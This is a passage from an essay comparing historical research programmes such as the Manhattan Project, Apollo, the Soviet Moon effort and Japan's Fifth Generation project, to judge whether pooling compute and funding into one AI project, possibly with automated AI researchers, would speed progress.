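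The machines worked, but ordinary computers had improved so quickly that hardly anyone wanted to buy special ones. In 1992, the ministry offered the programme's software to anyone for free.

Other approaches to AI were failing too, so the failure can't simply be blamed on the single direction. Between 1983 and 1993, the US Defense Department spent about $1 billion on Strategic Computing, which supported work on computer vision, speech, expert systems and several kinds of parallel computer. Alex Roland and Philip Shiman conclude in *Strategic Computing* (2002) that the programme also failed to achieve machine intelligence, although some of its parts succeeded. Variety gave the American programme some useful results, but it could not produce a breakthrough for which nobody yet had the methods or the computing power.

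### One budget and several approaches

| Effort | Who controlled the resources | Technical approaches | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Manhattan Project | One project | Several production methods, two main bomb designs | Two types of bomb in under three years |
| German uranium work | Competing groups, all small | Several reactor designs | No working reactor |
| Apollo | One agency | Several plans compared, then one | Landing in 1969 |
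| Soviet Moon programme | Competing design bureaus | Rival rockets and engines | Four failed launches, no landing |
| American missiles | Three services under one department | Several missiles, two kinds of fuel | Atlas in service in 1959, Polaris in 1960 |
| Human genome | One public project, then a private rival | Two sequencing strategies | Draft in 2000, public sequence finished in 2003 |
| Fifth Generation | One programme | One, chosen at the start | Working machines with few users |

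The table suggests that who controls the money and how many approaches it pays for are separate choices. The Manhattan Project and Japan's programme both pooled their money, but the Manhattan Project spent it on several approaches while Japan's programme committed to one. Calling both "centralised" hides this difference, which may have mattered most.

A pooled project may need only a few parallel approaches to get most of the benefit of trying several. According to RAND research that Lenfle cites, the gains from adding parallel attempts diminish rapidly beyond three or four.

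Division seems to have done the most harm when it left each group without something essential. Heisenberg's reactor needed more uranium than his team had, and Korolev's rocket needed the engine expertise and test stands that Glushko controlled. The American services, by contrast, could each finish a missile with their share of the money. Split AI projects would have the same problem as Heisenberg and Korolev if a useful training run needed more than a fifth of the chips.

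This pattern rests on seven famous efforts, and differences in funding explain much of it equally well. The pooled side had far more money in the races to build the atomic bomb and reach the Moon. The three American services also drew on a growing budget, so their success is weak evidence about the effects of dividing a fixed budget.

### How far the comparison with AI holds

None of these cases can test the claim that automation makes pooling more valuable, because people did the research in all of them. They involved control over staff, facilities and money, so they are closest to a full merger before automation. No government in these cases took the equipment from several competing projects and gave it to another while leaving everyone's staff where they were.

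The projects also spent their money differently from AI companies. Los Alamos accounted for only about 4 percent of the Manhattan Project's cost, and most of the rest paid for plants to produce uranium and plutonium. By contrast, OpenAI probably used only about a tenth of its research and training compute in 2024 for final training runs. The Manhattan Project is strong evidence that pooling helps a country afford enormous plants that can't be divided, and weaker evidence that it speeds up research. It would be more relevant to AI if the largest training runs took a much larger share of compute.

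A fixed goal also made central direction easier. Los Alamos settled on an implosion design in February 1945 and turned from exploring designs to finishing one. NASA did the same once it had chosen its route to the Moon. AI research has no comparable end point. A project that concentrated on one approach could reach the next milestone quickly and still fall behind later if that approach stopped improving. Success is also harder to recognise in AI than in a bomb test or a Moon landing, so the leaders of a pooled project would have less reliable evidence about which approaches to drop.

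Human staff caused several of the failures. Glushko could refuse an assignment, but AI researchers presumably would not. A pooled project could also give any number of them the skills of its best engine designer. Chips are also easier to reassign than people or test stands. Oppenheimer reorganised his laboratory in two weeks, which was fast for its size, but OpenAI moved more than half of the chips used by one group of models to other work within a week. If much of the value of parallel work lies in moving resources between approaches, as Lenfle argues, automation should help a pooled project get more of that value.

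But the head of a fully automated project could still reject the equivalent of thermal diffusion, or use personal prestige to block a competing experiment, as Heisenberg did. With faster research, a bad decision would also affect more work before anyone corrected it.

The most important difference is that an atomic bomb could not help design the next one. Groves had to pursue several methods at once because a success with one would not have given him more physicists to work on the others. An AI project whose first approach produced better AI researchers could use them to explore the approaches it had set aside. Committing early to one approach is therefore less dangerous than it would have been in 1942, as long as it works well enough to produce those researchers. If it doesn't, a rival that chose a better approach will have such researchers first.
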